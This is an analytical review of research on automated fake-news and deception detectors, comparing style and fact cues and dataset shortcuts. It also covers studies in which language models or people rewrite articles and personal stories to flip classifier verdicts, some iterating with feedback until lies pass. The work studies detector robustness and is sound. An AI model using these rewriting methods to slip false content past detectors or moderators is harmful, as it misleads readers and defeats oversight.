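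A change of topic can also make detectors less accurate. Lai, citing earlier work, reports that fake political stories use more religious language than real ones, whereas fake gossip differs from real gossip more in its emotional and psychological vocabulary. In a study that trained detectors on all topics but one and tested them on the one left out, they did relatively well on politics and relatively badly on entertainment. Another study found that detectors lose a substantial part of their accuracy when moved between PolitiFact and GossipCop.

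A classifier can treat topics unequally even if it wasn't trained on an unbalanced collection. Lai asked four large language models whether real GossipCop articles were fake. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of wrongly flagging articles was 10.1 percentage points higher for celebrity gossip than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. All the articles came from the same collection, so a difference between datasets cannot explain the result. However, gossip and hard news differ in their claims as well as their style, and claims about somebody's private life may be harder to verify.

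### What audits of the field found

Xiao and Mayer reviewed 248 well-cited papers on detecting misinformation with machine learning. Of the papers that reported performance, about 70% exceeded 80% accuracy on at least one task. But every method for assessing whole articles relied on a proxy, such as sentiment, genre or topic, instead of checking what the article claimed.

The tests were usually easy. Among the papers on whole articles, 42% trained and tested on the same news topics, such as one presidential election. In the full set of papers, fewer than 10% tested on news that was current when they were written, and fewer than 5% tested in real time. The few real-time tests showed large drops in performance. One classifier of whole websites may have learned to recognise abandoned sites rather than misinformation, because all the real news sites in its training data were still online but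 only 34% of the misinformation sites were.

Xiao and Mayer then repeated three influential studies. One, by Nasir and colleagues, used a neural network to classify news articles. The repeat had an accuracy of 0.995 on ISOT, matching the original's near-perfect result. To test whether the network had learned the Reuters house style, Xiao and Mayer collected 100 new articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times* in May 2023, which they assumed were all true. The network classified 72.7% of the Reuters articles and 67.3% of the *Times* articles as true.

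This large fall only partly fits the house-style explanation. A detector of Reuters style should have classified nearly all the new Reuters articles as real and far fewer from *The New York Times*, but the gap between the two outlets was small and not statistically significant. Something besides the outlet must have changed. The new articles were published years later than those in ISOT, covered science and entertainment as well as politics, and were excerpts of 100 to 300 words.

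Xiao and Mayer also edited half of the articles in each set to make the facts wrong without changing the style. Accuracy on the edited sets was about 50%. For *The New York Times*, the network passed 71% of the true articles and 74% of the false ones, so it could not tell them apart. The error rates for Reuters are harder to accept, because they imply that the network rejected every true article in the edited set, although it had passed most of the Reuters articles before the editing.

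The network did no better on FA-KES, a collection of about 800 articles on the Syrian war. The labels come from comparing each article's details with a database of casualties, so they depend on the facts reported and not on the outlet's reputation. The network's accuracy was 0.521, slightly lower than if it had called every article true. Its error rates show that it flagged true and false articles almost equally often.

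The other two replications looked at accounts and whole sites rather than articles. A detector of troll accounts on Reddit used six features, but only one, a count of comments, consistently gave an accuracy above 0.6 by itself. A system that rated news sites used web traffic, social media and other signals besides text, but text alone did about as well in 11 of 12 tests. Its factuality ratings also correlated closely with the sites' political leanings, so part of its score may have come from recognising politics.

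### Can a correlated cue still be useful?

Style can still be useful. An operator who wants fewer hoaxes on a platform may not care why a cue works, and the cue will keep catching hoaxes if their writers don't change their style. Taboada compares this to spam filtering. Classifiers catch crude spam by its wording, and they could remove the most blatant fake news in the same way, though not stories like the one about the shark. For lies, an accuracy of 74% is also much better than 54%. Xiao and Mayer themselves see promise in systems that prioritize urgent cases for human moderators, and a weak cue can help with that because a person makes the final decision.

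But the argument holds only if writers do not adapt and the outlets, topics and kinds of text also stay roughly the same. Pfründer and colleagues trained classifiers on personal stories, and these did little better than guessing on hotel reviews, though no guest had changed their writing to fool them. Texts also change style for innocent reasons when people summarise or translate them. When a language model paraphrased lies that the classifier had confidently caught, the classifier missed about a third of them, even though the request did not mention deception.

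Where the outlets do stay the same, a list of unreliable outlets could do much of what the classifier does. The list would need fewer resources, and anyone could inspect it and dispute an entry.

False alarms also affect some kinds of true stories more than others. Lai recalls that the celebrity site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. A filter that rates gossip as less credible would be most likely to hold back a report like that during that hour, when the story was new. Its overall accuracy might still look good, because such reports are a small part of the news it handles.

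### Why correlations cannot settle the matter

When a classifier's accuracy falls on new data, it must have relied on something that did not carry over, which may or may not have been style. A classifier that had learned facts about American politics in 2016 would also do worse on news from 2023, because many of the relevant facts would be new. Success on a new outlet does not prove that a classifier detects falsehood either, since false stories from the training outlet and the new one may share a tone.

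Researchers can narrow down what a classifier responds to by comparing true and false articles from the same outlet, on the same topic and from the same week. This rules out outlet, topic and date as explanations, but not differences that nobody thought to match. For instance, people who invent stories may write in a hurry and have no editor. If every false article in a collection is also unedited, adding more articles of the same kind will not show whether a classifier responds to the falsehood or to the lack of editing.

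Loconte and colleagues reported a predicted accuracy of only 12.8% for labels based on weak evidence, such as human raters' impressions. They warned readers not to take this number at face value, because such labels occurred almost entirely in material from online sources and the analysis could not separate the effect of the labels from that of the material.

To find out whether a detector flags the shark story because it is false, researchers have to replace the invented details with true ones, leave the rest of the prose unchanged, and run the detector again. Matching, however thorough, would not show this.

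## Experiments that change the facts and keep the style

An experimenter can also reverse the shark test by making a true article false and leaving the rest of the prose unchanged. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), including several of the researchers who built the crossed test on FEVER, did this in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They suspected that language models would defeat detectors that rely on style. A language model writes in much the same way whether its next sentence is true or false, whereas people may write differently when they lie.

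Schuster and colleagues took their detector from Grover, a language model that Rowan Zellers and colleagues had trained on news articles. Grover can write articles and has a classifier that labels an article as human-written or machine-written. For the results below, Schuster and colleagues retrained this classifier on examples from each task. Without such examples, it did very poorly at telling true text from false.

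### A false answer at the end of a true story

The first dataset uses CNN articles that come with questions. The researchers put a question at the end of each article and had Grover write an answer. In one article, Argentina's president, Cristina Fernández, defends a tax on grain exports and calls for dialogue with protesting farmers. The question was who had appealed for dialogue and respect, and Grover named Hilda Duhalde, one of Fernández's opponents. People discarded the nonsensical answers (29%) and labelled an answer false if it contained any false statement. The researchers then deleted the sentence that seemed to hold the correct answer, so the detector could not look it up in the article.

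The retrained detector distinguished true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that accuracy came from answer length. False answers tended to be longer, because a long answer has more chances to contain a mistake, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. On answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

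Two volunteers tried the task on about 100 examples. One had only the text, like the detector, and got an F1 score of 0.68, against the detector's 0.71. The other could look things up and got 0.84. With one person in each role, the small gap between the first volunteer and the detector means little. The gain from outside sources is large enough to take more seriously, although the second volunteer may just have been better at the task.

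### Adding and removing "not"

For the second dataset, the researchers reversed statements in *New York Times* articles. They deleted "not" or "no" in some places and added the same number elsewhere, so that a detector couldn't succeed by counting negations. They used the probabilities of GPT-2, an early language model, to find places where a new "not" would read naturally. In one original article, about Betsy DeVos's confirmation hearing for US education secretary, an exasperated senator tells her that a law on special education is federal law. In the altered version, the senator says, "It's not federal law."

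The table compares the results with tests in which the detector only had to recognise machine-written text.

| Text | What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN article with a machine-written answer | True and false answers | 71% |
| *New York Times* article, 2 negations changed | Original and altered articles | 53% |
| The same, 6 changed | Original and altered articles | 65% |
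| The same, 10 changed | Original and altered articles | 65% |
| CNN article with an answer | Human and machine answers | 83% |
| News article with about 1% machine-written text at the end | Human and machine endings | 95% |
| Whole article | Human and machine articles | 94% |

With two changes, the detector performed close to chance, and even with ten it caught only 47% of the altered articles. People did better on the articles with two changes, with an F1 score of 0.74, but the researchers had highlighted the negations for them, and people still missed 41% of the altered articles. Some of these misses were arguably due to the dataset, because the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them.

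Schuster and colleagues conclude that style-based detection fails against this kind of misinformation. "Fails" is a little strong for 71% and 65%, and they tested only one detector, which is now old. The comparison between the two kinds of task is more convincing. The same detector could spot a single machine-written sentence in an otherwise human article, so it was sensitive to small changes, but much less so to whether the sentence was true.

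### When "machine-written" comes to mean "fake"

Many collections don't separate falsehood from machine authorship. If all the fakes in a collection are machine-written, a detector trained on it may learn to spot machine prose, and it will then also flag honest writers who used a language model to tidy up an article. Su, Cardie and Nakov, in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, criticize earlier research for either ignoring machine-written news or assuming that all of it was fake.

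Even a careful method of altering facts can create this problem. Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025), in *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, listed the facts in articles about COVID-19, changed some of them and had Meta's language model Llama rewrite the articles. One article credited the Illinois Department of Public Health, and the rewritten version credited a "Department of Food and Beverage" instead. The fakes therefore differ from the untouched originals in both their facts and their author, and a classifier could use either difference.

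Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, measured how much this can distort a detector. They had ChatGPT write new fake articles from the headlines and descriptions of fake stories from PolitiFact and GossipCop. They then trained ten detectors on human-written real news, human-written fakes and ChatGPT's fakes. On the GossipCop material, the detectors caught 98–100% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56–78% of the human ones.

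To find out why, the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles. The detectors labeled 80–93% of the human-written real articles as real, but only 24–58% of the paraphrases. In a sample of 100 pairs from each collection, two annotators rated the paraphrases about as readable and authentic as the originals, and a measure of similarity in meaning averaged 0.95 out of 1. Nobody checked every fact, but small paraphrasing errors probably don't explain why most detectors rejected more than half of the paraphrases.

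The training data explain it better. ChatGPT's fakes differed from real human-written news in more ways than human fakes did, including punctuation, sentence complexity and emotional wording. The training data also contained no truthful articles by ChatGPT, so labeling machine prose as fake was never an error in training. When Su and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on features that did not separate human from machine fakes, it caught fewer machine fakes (86.5%, down from 95.8%) and more human ones (53.9%, up from 47.3%). Its overall accuracy fell because the shortcut of treating machine prose as fake had worked on this collection.

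Adding ChatGPT's paraphrases of real articles to the training data raised the share of such paraphrases that the detectors classified as real to 89–95%. It also helped the detectors catch more human-written fakes on GossipCop. This removes the penalty for machine-written prose, but the detectors may now rely on other shortcuts.

*The Role of Sentiment Shift* seems to contradict this result. It reports that detectors had more trouble with fake news paraphrased by a language model than with fake news written by humans. The two findings are compatible if the detectors were trained on different mixtures of text. A detector trained on thousands of fake machine-written articles and no true ones will tend to label machine prose as fake. One trained only on human writing probably won't, and a paraphrase may remove the sensational wording it learned to look for.

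### Putting both classes through the same rewriting

*Cross-LLM Paraphrase Laundering* (June 2026) tested for the shortcut more directly. It first measured how well detectors separated untouched real articles from fake ones that a chain of language models had rewritten. It then put the real articles through the same chains, so that both groups were in machine prose, and measured again. On WELFake, the average detector's AUROC fell from about 99% to about 62%, and the largest detectors scored close to chance. The fall was mild on IFND, a collection of Indian news, and almost zero on GossipCop.

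The study attributes the fall to detectors that recognise AI writing, but the detectors may instead have learned to recognise news-agency prose. The fakes were rewritten in both tests, so the fall must come from what the rewriting did to the real articles. Many of WELFake's true articles are the Reuters reports from ISOT. Mehdiyev (2026), in *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, describes ISOT's fakes as the work of hyperpartisan publishers, and removed the Reuters datelines from its true articles because any classifier could use them as a shortcut. A detector that labelled agency prose true and everything else false would do very well in the first test and fail in the second, where the real articles no longer read like Reuters. On either explanation the detector relied on style, but only the first requires it to have learned anything about AI. A long chain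 of rewriting could also have blurred some facts in the real articles, which would make the second test harder for any detector.

True and fake articles differ less in tone in GossipCop, where both are mostly about celebrities. Lai also had to separate the true articles into gossip, hard news, opinion and promotional pieces, so no single style marks an article as true. Whatever the detectors used on GossipCop survived the rewriting, and it could have been either the claims or the topic. For example, if the fake stories were mostly about break-ups and the true ones mostly about award shows, a paraphrase would preserve that difference. A detector that did poorly in the first test would also have had little accuracy to lose. The near-zero fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that detectors trained on GossipCop respond to truth.

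Su and colleagues found a severe bias against machine prose on GossipCop material, where the later study found almost no effect. This is probably because Su and colleagues had added 4,084 machine-written fakes to the collection, introducing a shortcut that the original dataset lacked.

### Current models and small falsehoods

Grover contained far less knowledge about the world than current language models do, so the early results may no longer hold. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 6,798 machine-written fake articles based on claims that Snopes had checked. Some of the articles expand a false claim into a whole story, while others slightly alter a detail of a true claim.

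| Model | Stories built on a false claim, caught | Stories with a slightly altered detail, caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 29% | 1–2% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 87–89% | 41–52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92–95% | 49–66% |

The ranges cover different reasoning settings and two ways of polishing the articles. The same models wrote and polished both kinds of story, so machine origin can't explain why the small distortions are harder to catch. The improvement since GPT-4o is large but hard to interpret. Every article in the collection is fake, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%, and the newer models may score higher partly because they flag any article more readily. The Snopes verdicts may also have been in their training data.

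*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) avoids both problems by using news from 2026, which the models could not have learned about in training, and by including genuine articles. Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash read each text alone, with the date but without a search tool, and judged whether it was fabricated. Together they flagged 99.7% of wholly invented articles. The researchers also changed one fact in each of 46 genuine articles. The models flagged 35% of these, but also 34% of untouched genuine passages and 47% of a separate set of genuine articles. These figures give no evidence that changing one fact made the models more likely to flag an article.

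So the early result still holds for small changes to recent news, even with models far stronger than Grover. It now holds less well for older claims, where a model can compare the text with what it has learned.

The models had no knowledge of the events, so the 99.7% also needs an explanation. An invented event may be unlikely in itself, which would be a sensible reason to flag it. But the invented articles were written by a language model and named no real journalist or outlet. Zhang and Stadie had screened them for odd style, yet a detector of machine-written text still placed about a third of the stock-market articles outside the normal range for genuine news. Machine authorship and thin sourcing may therefore have contributed to the result. The models' apparent skill disappeared on the articles with one changed fact, which kept their human prose and nearly all of their original details.

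### Is a one-word change an unfair test?

A defender of these classifiers could rightly object that some of these experiments are impossible to pass, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a bridge reopened on Tuesday or Wednesday. Schuster and colleagues deleted the sentence that held the answer, and their volunteer without sources did no better than the detector. Zhang and Stadie's models could not have had information about the news. Low scores in these cases show that the information was missing, and a better classifier of the same kind would not find it either.

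Other small changes do leave evidence in the text. The altered DeVos article says early on that the statute on special education is federal law, and later has the senator say it isn't. A careful reader could notice the contradiction without knowing anything about American schools.

Background knowledge can also help. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) gave language models and human experts two versions of a research abstract, one with altered results, and had them choose the original. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the experts 63.4%. The models seemed to benefit from combining information across the whole abstract, including the methods, rather than judging the altered passage alone. It is therefore too strong to say that a classifier built on a language model has no access to facts.

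This success is a limited defence of guardrails. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a model's choice was the version to which it gave the higher probability per word. Models trained on reversed text also did well, so a high score doesn't require anything like a human reading of the study. The models also had both versions to compare, whereas a guardrail sees only one. Comparison makes a big difference. When Zhang and Stadie told models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time. Without that hint, a group of four models flagged 46% of the genuine passages.

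Medical records are a fairer test of single texts, because the evidence is often in the record and the medical knowledge is in the training data. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tests 15 language models on pairs of clinical notes that differ by one sentence, which is wrong in one of the two. The models could find the relevant evidence but could not reliably judge it. Their score is the share of pairs in which they classify both notes correctly, so a model that flags every note scores zero, despite an F1 score of 0.67. A model with 60% accuracy on individual notes could score anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how often its correct answers fall in the same pair.

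If a classifier cannot determine from the text when the bridge reopened, it should give both versions the same, well-calibrated score. If 20% of such announcements were false, it would be a mistake to give both versions a 2% chance of being false because they sound like a news agency. The classifier's accuracy on the pair would be 50% either way, so a fair test of one-word changes also has to check its confidence.

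## Experiments that change the style and keep the facts

If a detector responds to what an article claims, its classification should stay the same when someone rewrites the article in another tone. Wu and colleagues ran the best-known test of this in 2023, using GPT-3.5 to make fake articles read like CNN and real ones like the *National Enquirer*. One fake article from the LUN dataset claimed that cannabis oil was an effective treatment for cancer. A detector built on RoBERTa flagged the original but not two restyled versions.

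Wu and colleagues trained 10 of their 13 detectors on articles from that collection. The other three were general-purpose language models that they simply prompted to classify each article as real or fake. The table shows F1 scores for four of the detectors before and after the rewriting.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained) | 87 → 76 | 74 → 71 | 82 → 52 |
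| KPT (trained) | 88 → 74 | 74 → 72 | 84 → 52 |
| GPT-3.5 (only asked) | 70 → 42 | 56 → 40 | 80 → 60 |
| LLaMA2-13B (only asked) | 63 → 33 | 54 → 26 | 71 → 33 |

The 38-point loss that people usually quote from this experiment is the result for LLaMA2-13B, an early open model not trained for the task, on the LUN dataset. The trained detectors lost 13 to 32 points on LUN, 9 to 15 on PolitiFact, and only about 3 to 6 on GossipCop.

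These F1 scores are averages over the two classes, real and fake. A program that gives every article the same label scores 33 on a balanced collection. LLaMA2-13B's 33 on LUN could therefore mean that it had nearly stopped distinguishing between articles, or that it often mistook real articles for fake ones and fake for real. Its 26 on GossipCop is below what a program that always gives the same label would score, so it must have mislabeled more than half of the articles there.

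Wu and colleagues attribute the large losses on LUN to its satire, hoaxes and propaganda, each of which has a recognisable style that a detector can learn. Both classes in GossipCop are mostly celebrity news, so an article's style is less useful for predicting its label.

### Which half of the disguise did the damage

The researchers made fake news look respectable and real news look disreputable, though people tend to remember the experiment as a warning about the first. Repeating the test with *The New York Times* in place of CNN and *The Sun* in place of the *National Enquirer* helps to separate the two effects. RoBERTa's score on LUN rose by only about one point, from 52 to 54, with *The New York Times*, and rose to 68 with *The Sun*.

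Only the real articles differ between the *National Enquirer* and *The Sun* versions of the test, so about half of RoBERTa's 30-point loss on LUN came from the particular way GPT-3.5 rewrote true stories. The comparison can't show how much the CNN style contributed, because the *New York Times* style may have disguised the fakes equally well.

### Did the facts survive?

To test whether rewriting changed the facts, Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the same model that had done the rewriting, to extract the central claim from one version of an article and compare it with the other version. GPT-3.5 classified the claim as supported in 86–89% of the pairs from GossipCop and LUN. But these pairs came from a different set of rewrites, in an objective tone, that the researchers had made to train a more robust detector. They did not run this check on the CNN and *National Enquirer* versions.

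Rewriting an article's style can change its details even when the central claim survives. One article describes photos of a politician's daughter smoking marijuana "just a month ago". In the objective version, the photos show her "allegedly" smoking it "not long ago". Both changes make the text more sober, but they also weaken the claim.

The opposite problem could affect the real articles. A language model that imitates a scandal sheet may well add a scandalous detail, and a detector that then flags the article would be partly right. This probably doesn't explain most of the loss on LUN. If the rewriting had made 14% of the labels wrong, that would account for at most about half of RoBERTa's 30-point loss. But the share of wrong labels among the *National Enquirer* versions is unknown.

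### Wrong and still confident

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, gave the same rewritten articles to three somewhat newer models, again without training them for the task. The table shows accuracy on the original articles and on whichever of the four publisher pairings lowered accuracy most.

| Model | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
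|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74% → 33% | 60% → 33% | 87% → 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% → 32% | 62% → 31% | 89% → 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% → 37% | 59% → 36% | 77% → 40% |

All nine scores, which are the worst cases, fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, as happens when a rewrite reverses a shortcut. But averaged over all four pairings, LLaMA-3's accuracy on LUN was about 49%, so on that measure it could no longer separate the classes but did not systematically reverse them.

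The study mainly examined how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Singh and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten bands by confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. For LLaMA-3 on the original LUN articles, the average gap was only 1.6 percentage points, so its confidence was a good guide to how often it was right. After the rewriting, the gap was about 32 points larger. It grew by 23 to 35 points across all nine combinations of model and collection.

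If an operator blocks or passes texts automatically when the model's confidence is high and sends the rest to a person, many of the rewritten articles would be misclassified and never reach a person.

Singh and colleagues also looked at where in the network the confidence came from. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the state after each layer into a provisional answer. On the original articles, the models became overconfident soon after an answer emerged, and the last layers then brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. On the rewritten articles, accuracy stalled at or below 50% in the upper layers while confidence stayed near 95%, and the last layers did not correct the mismatch.

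### Sensational rewrites and sober ones

In a second comparison, Singh and colleagues used articles that GPT-3.5 had rewritten to give real and fake news the same tone, which was objective, neutral, sensational or emotional. The objective and neutral versions changed the gap between confidence and accuracy by −3 to +10 points, and on GossipCop they raised accuracy slightly. The sensational and emotional versions widened the gap by 22 to 40 points and cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level.

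This result suggests that fakes disguised in a sober tone are not the main danger. If they were, the sober versions should have lowered accuracy, because more fakes would have gone undetected. A model that flags anything alarming would instead lose accuracy on the sensational versions, because it would flag real articles without missing any more fakes.

Checking whether that happened requires the errors for each class, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge they don't report. LUN's test set has 750 real and 750 fake articles, so LLaMA-3's accuracy of 37% under the strongest attack means that it classified about 556 of the 1,500 correctly. The same accuracy could come from a model that flags every real article and catches 556 fakes, which would be a nuisance to honest publishers, or from one that passes every fake and 556 of the real articles, which would be useless against dishonest publishers.

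The study also lacks a control task. Small models may handle the sensational rewrites badly whatever the question, because the texts are strange. Singh and colleagues propose asking the models something else about the same rewrites, such as their topic. If the models still recognised the topics, the problem would be specific to judging truth; otherwise, much of the drop in accuracy could come from the strangeness of the text. General confusion would normally push accuracy towards 50%, not below it, but a model that answers "fake" whenever a text looks odd could score lower, since only the real articles were rewritten in a tabloid style. GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, and its sensational prose may be more uniform than that of human tabloid writers.

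### Counting the verdicts that changed

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, do report errors for each class, for LLaMA-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of Singh and colleagues' models. A language model rewrote every test article from PolitiFact and GossipCop in a positive, a negative and a neutral tone, with instructions to keep the facts. The researchers then counted how the verdicts changed. Their counts for GossipCop, which has 792 articles in each class, give these totals:

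| Version of the articles | Fake articles flagged | Real articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 267 (34%) | 159 (20%) |
| Neutral | 201 (25%) | 162 (20%) |
| Positive | 438 (55%) | 401 (51%) |
| Negative | 505 (64%) | 431 (54%) |

The neutral and negative versions form a crossed test, with real and fake articles in each tone. Switching from neutral to negative raised the flag rate by about 36 points on average, compared with only about 7 for switching from real to fake. On these articles, the model's output depended far more on tone than on the label. The same calculation for PolitiFact gives 24 points for tone and 31 for the label. That is a better result, but it rests on only 90 articles, and some of the 31 points may reflect topic or other features that the rewriting did not change.

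An overall score may not show these changes. The model's F1 score on GossipCop was 54.4 for the original articles and 54.3 for the negative versions, even though the negative tone reversed 632 of its 1,584 verdicts. The model caught more fakes but also raised more false alarms, and the effects on the score almost cancelled out.

The breakdown also shows that a neutral tone helps fake news evade detection. The model detected 201 fakes on GossipCop when they were written in that tone, down from 267, and 16 of 45 on PolitiFact, down from 22. Of the three tones, neutral lowered the F1 score most on both collections, the opposite of what Singh and colleagues found.

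Tone may still have had the same effect in both studies, making the models flag emotional articles more and neutral ones less. The change in overall score would then depend on which errors each model made on the original articles. LLaMA-3.1 had correctly labeled all 45 original real PolitiFact articles as real, so a more neutral tone could not reduce its false alarms there and could only make it miss more fakes. The studies also used different articles and different versions of the model. It is hard to tell which of these differences matters without Singh and colleagues' separate error rates for real and fake articles.

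Tahmasebi and colleagues had an expert compare 30 of the PolitiFact rewrites with their originals, ten for each tone. The expert found changed facts in none of the neutral rewrites but in 30% of the negative ones, mostly because the rewriter had altered quotations. Some of the real articles that the model flagged only after rewriting may therefore have become inaccurate. But I doubt this explains much on GossipCop, because the model was poor at separating true from false there even before the rewriting.

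The same study complicates one of Wu and colleagues' more reassuring results. In a harder test, the rewriter gave real articles a negative tone and fake ones a positive tone. RoBERTa, trained on GossipCop, lost 16 points of F1, compared with 3 points when the rewriter imitated CNN and the *National Enquirer*. A small loss under one kind of rewriting is therefore weak evidence that a detector ignores style, because the rewriter may not have changed the feature the detector relied on.

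### Rewriting lies about personal experience

News articles are hard to use in these experiments because rewriting one can change whether it is true. Invented personal stories are easier to use because they are still invented after being paraphrased. Pfründer and colleagues used such stories in an experiment and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

The researchers chose ModernBERT from the four classifiers they had trained on Hippocorpus. It had an accuracy of 78% and an AUROC of 0.86 on unseen stories. The attackers were people recruited online and the language model Llama 3.3. Each attacker received one story and had up to ten attempts to reverse the classifier's label while keeping the meaning and staying within 20 words of the original length. After each attempt, attackers saw the new label and the classifier's confidence, but they could not see inside the classifier. After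 exclusions, 501 sequences of attempts remained, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

| Attacker | Lies that passed as truthful | Truths that came to look deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

People could shift the classifier's output in either direction about half the time. Llama was much better at disguising lies but almost never managed to make a true story look false.

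The changes in wording help explain this. When people disguised a lie, they used fewer words about thinking, such as "know" or "because", and their stories scored higher on a measure of sensory, spatial and emotional detail. When they made a truth look deceptive, they did the reverse. Llama raised the score for detail and cut the words about thinking in both tasks, so it moved true stories further towards the style the classifier labelled honest.

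One story in the experiment describes taking a niece out for waffles. The classifier rated the original deceptive with 84% confidence. A human attacker made it more casual, with loose punctuation and phrases such as "it felt really nice", and the classifier rated that version truthful with 78% confidence. Llama's first attempt used the phrases "lovely niece" and "lasting memories", and the classifier still rated it deceptive, but with only 50.4% confidence.

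Pfründer and colleagues suggest that Llama's training to be helpful and honest may have left it without a usable representation of how deception sounds. A simpler possibility is that the classifier, which was trained on stories by people, classified fluent, polished prose as truthful. Llama produces such prose whatever it is asked to do.

To test how much the intention to deceive mattered, the researchers also had Llama paraphrase each story once without mentioning deception. The classifier then labeled 35.4% of the lies truthful, but only 0.8% of the truths deceptive. When the task mentioned the classifier, Llama's first attempt disguised 53.8% of the lies. The 35.4% should be compared with this figure rather than the 90.6%, which allowed up to ten attempts with feedback. Paraphrasing without a deceptive aim therefore accounted for most of the first attempt's success, and the aim added 18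 percentage points.

Su and colleagues found the opposite bias in detectors trained on data in which all the machine-written text was fake news. The ModernBERT classifier was trained on no machine-written stories.

### Why the attack left an AUROC of 0.77

Pfründer and colleagues attacked only the 262 of 505 test stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. A story labelled with 55% confidence changes its label after a tiny shift, so including such stories would have made weak attacks look strong.

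The stories were selected for their extreme scores, and such scores tend to become less extreme after any change, so part of the fall in confidence would have happened anyway. The classifier had also labelled every selected story correctly before the attack, so their AUROC started at 1.0. Comparing the 0.77 after Llama's attack with 0.86, the AUROC for the whole test set, therefore understates the loss.

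The AUROC stayed as high as 0.77, even though the classifier caught only 9% of the rewritten lies, because AUROC measures ranking and true stories still tended to rank as more truthful than lies. A sequence of attempts ended as soon as the label changed, so nothing pushed a lie far past the halfway point. On average, Llama's best attempts lowered the classifier's confidence that a lie was a lie by 59 points. A lie that started at 90% would end at about 31%, or 69% truthful. Llama's attempts to discredit true stories lowered their scores by only about 9 points, so a true story that started at 90% truthful would end at about 81%. The classifier would label both stories truthful but still rank the true one higher.

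An operator could try to use this by moving the threshold, for instance to flag every story that scores below 75% truthful. That would catch the lie in the example but also flag more honest stories, and an attacker who can see the scores could keep rewriting until the lie passed the new threshold. Moving the threshold would help less against the human attacks, which left an AUROC of 0.59.

To check meaning, the researchers had 349 raters judge how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the story. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama's versions averaged 3.66 and the originals 3.56. The human versions averaged 3.15, so the researchers removed the 70 with the lowest ratings. Comparing a version with a short summary can't show whether the story's details survived. Llama's version of the waffle story, for example, leaves out that the writer picked up the niece at around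 nine in the morning.

The success rates also depend on the choice of attacker and target. Pfründer and colleagues tried three language models as attackers and chose Llama because it was the most effective. In that comparison, Llama lowered the classifier's confidence in lies by an average of 60 points, versus 46 for Gemma 4 and 35 for Qwen 3. The researchers attacked only one classifier.

A simple classifier, which a defender might use to detect the rewriting itself, picked up Llama's wording rather than lying. It separated Llama's versions from the originals without error on 114 test texts.

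### Tone or topic?

Rewriting has changed many verdicts so far, but Lai found much smaller effects with stronger models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 had wrongly flagged true celebrity gossip more often than true hard news. To test whether the gossipy tone caused this, Lai had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 true entertainment articles as hard news, then had four models judge both versions.

| Model | Originals called fake | Hard-news versions called fake |
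|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Rewriting the entertainment articles as hard news did not lead either model to accept more of them. DeepSeek accepted three articles it had rejected in their original form and rejected three it had accepted. GPT-5.2 switched to accepting two and to rejecting seven, a difference that could easily be chance. It rejected a report on legal filings involving the Kardashian family in both versions. Lai concludes that tone alone does not explain why the models tend to reject entertainment news, which leaves the subject matter as a likely cause.

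Lai's other results support the same conclusion. Of 85 false alarms by DeepSeek and GPT-5.2, 34% came with the explanation that claims about private life are impossible to verify, 25% with the explanation that entertainment journalism is a poor source, and another 7% with both. These explanations may not be the real causes of the verdicts. But when Lai told DeepSeek to judge as a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment, 77 of its 155 false alarms disappeared, and it still caught about as many fakes as before. The articles were the same with and without the instruction, so their tone can't have caused the change. The instruction made little difference for GPT-5.2.

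The style swap is a fairly weak test. The hard-news versions were about 40% shorter and kept only about half of the names of people, places and organisations, and an article with fewer names may look less credible. Lai checked ten rewrites by hand and found the key facts intact in nine. The verdicts were also unstable. A second run of DeepSeek on 249 of its false alarms, with the same settings, reversed 94 of the verdicts, so three changes in each direction may be just noise.

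Lai also tested only one direction, from gossip to hard news. In the counts by Tahmasebi and colleagues, a neutral tone barely changed the number of false alarms on real celebrity news (159 before, 162 after), but an emotional tone more than doubled it. The two studies are therefore compatible, and Lai's result does not show that GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek would ignore a sensational rewrite. It also does not show how often a hard-news style would help a fake article avoid detection, because all 50 of Lai's articles were true.

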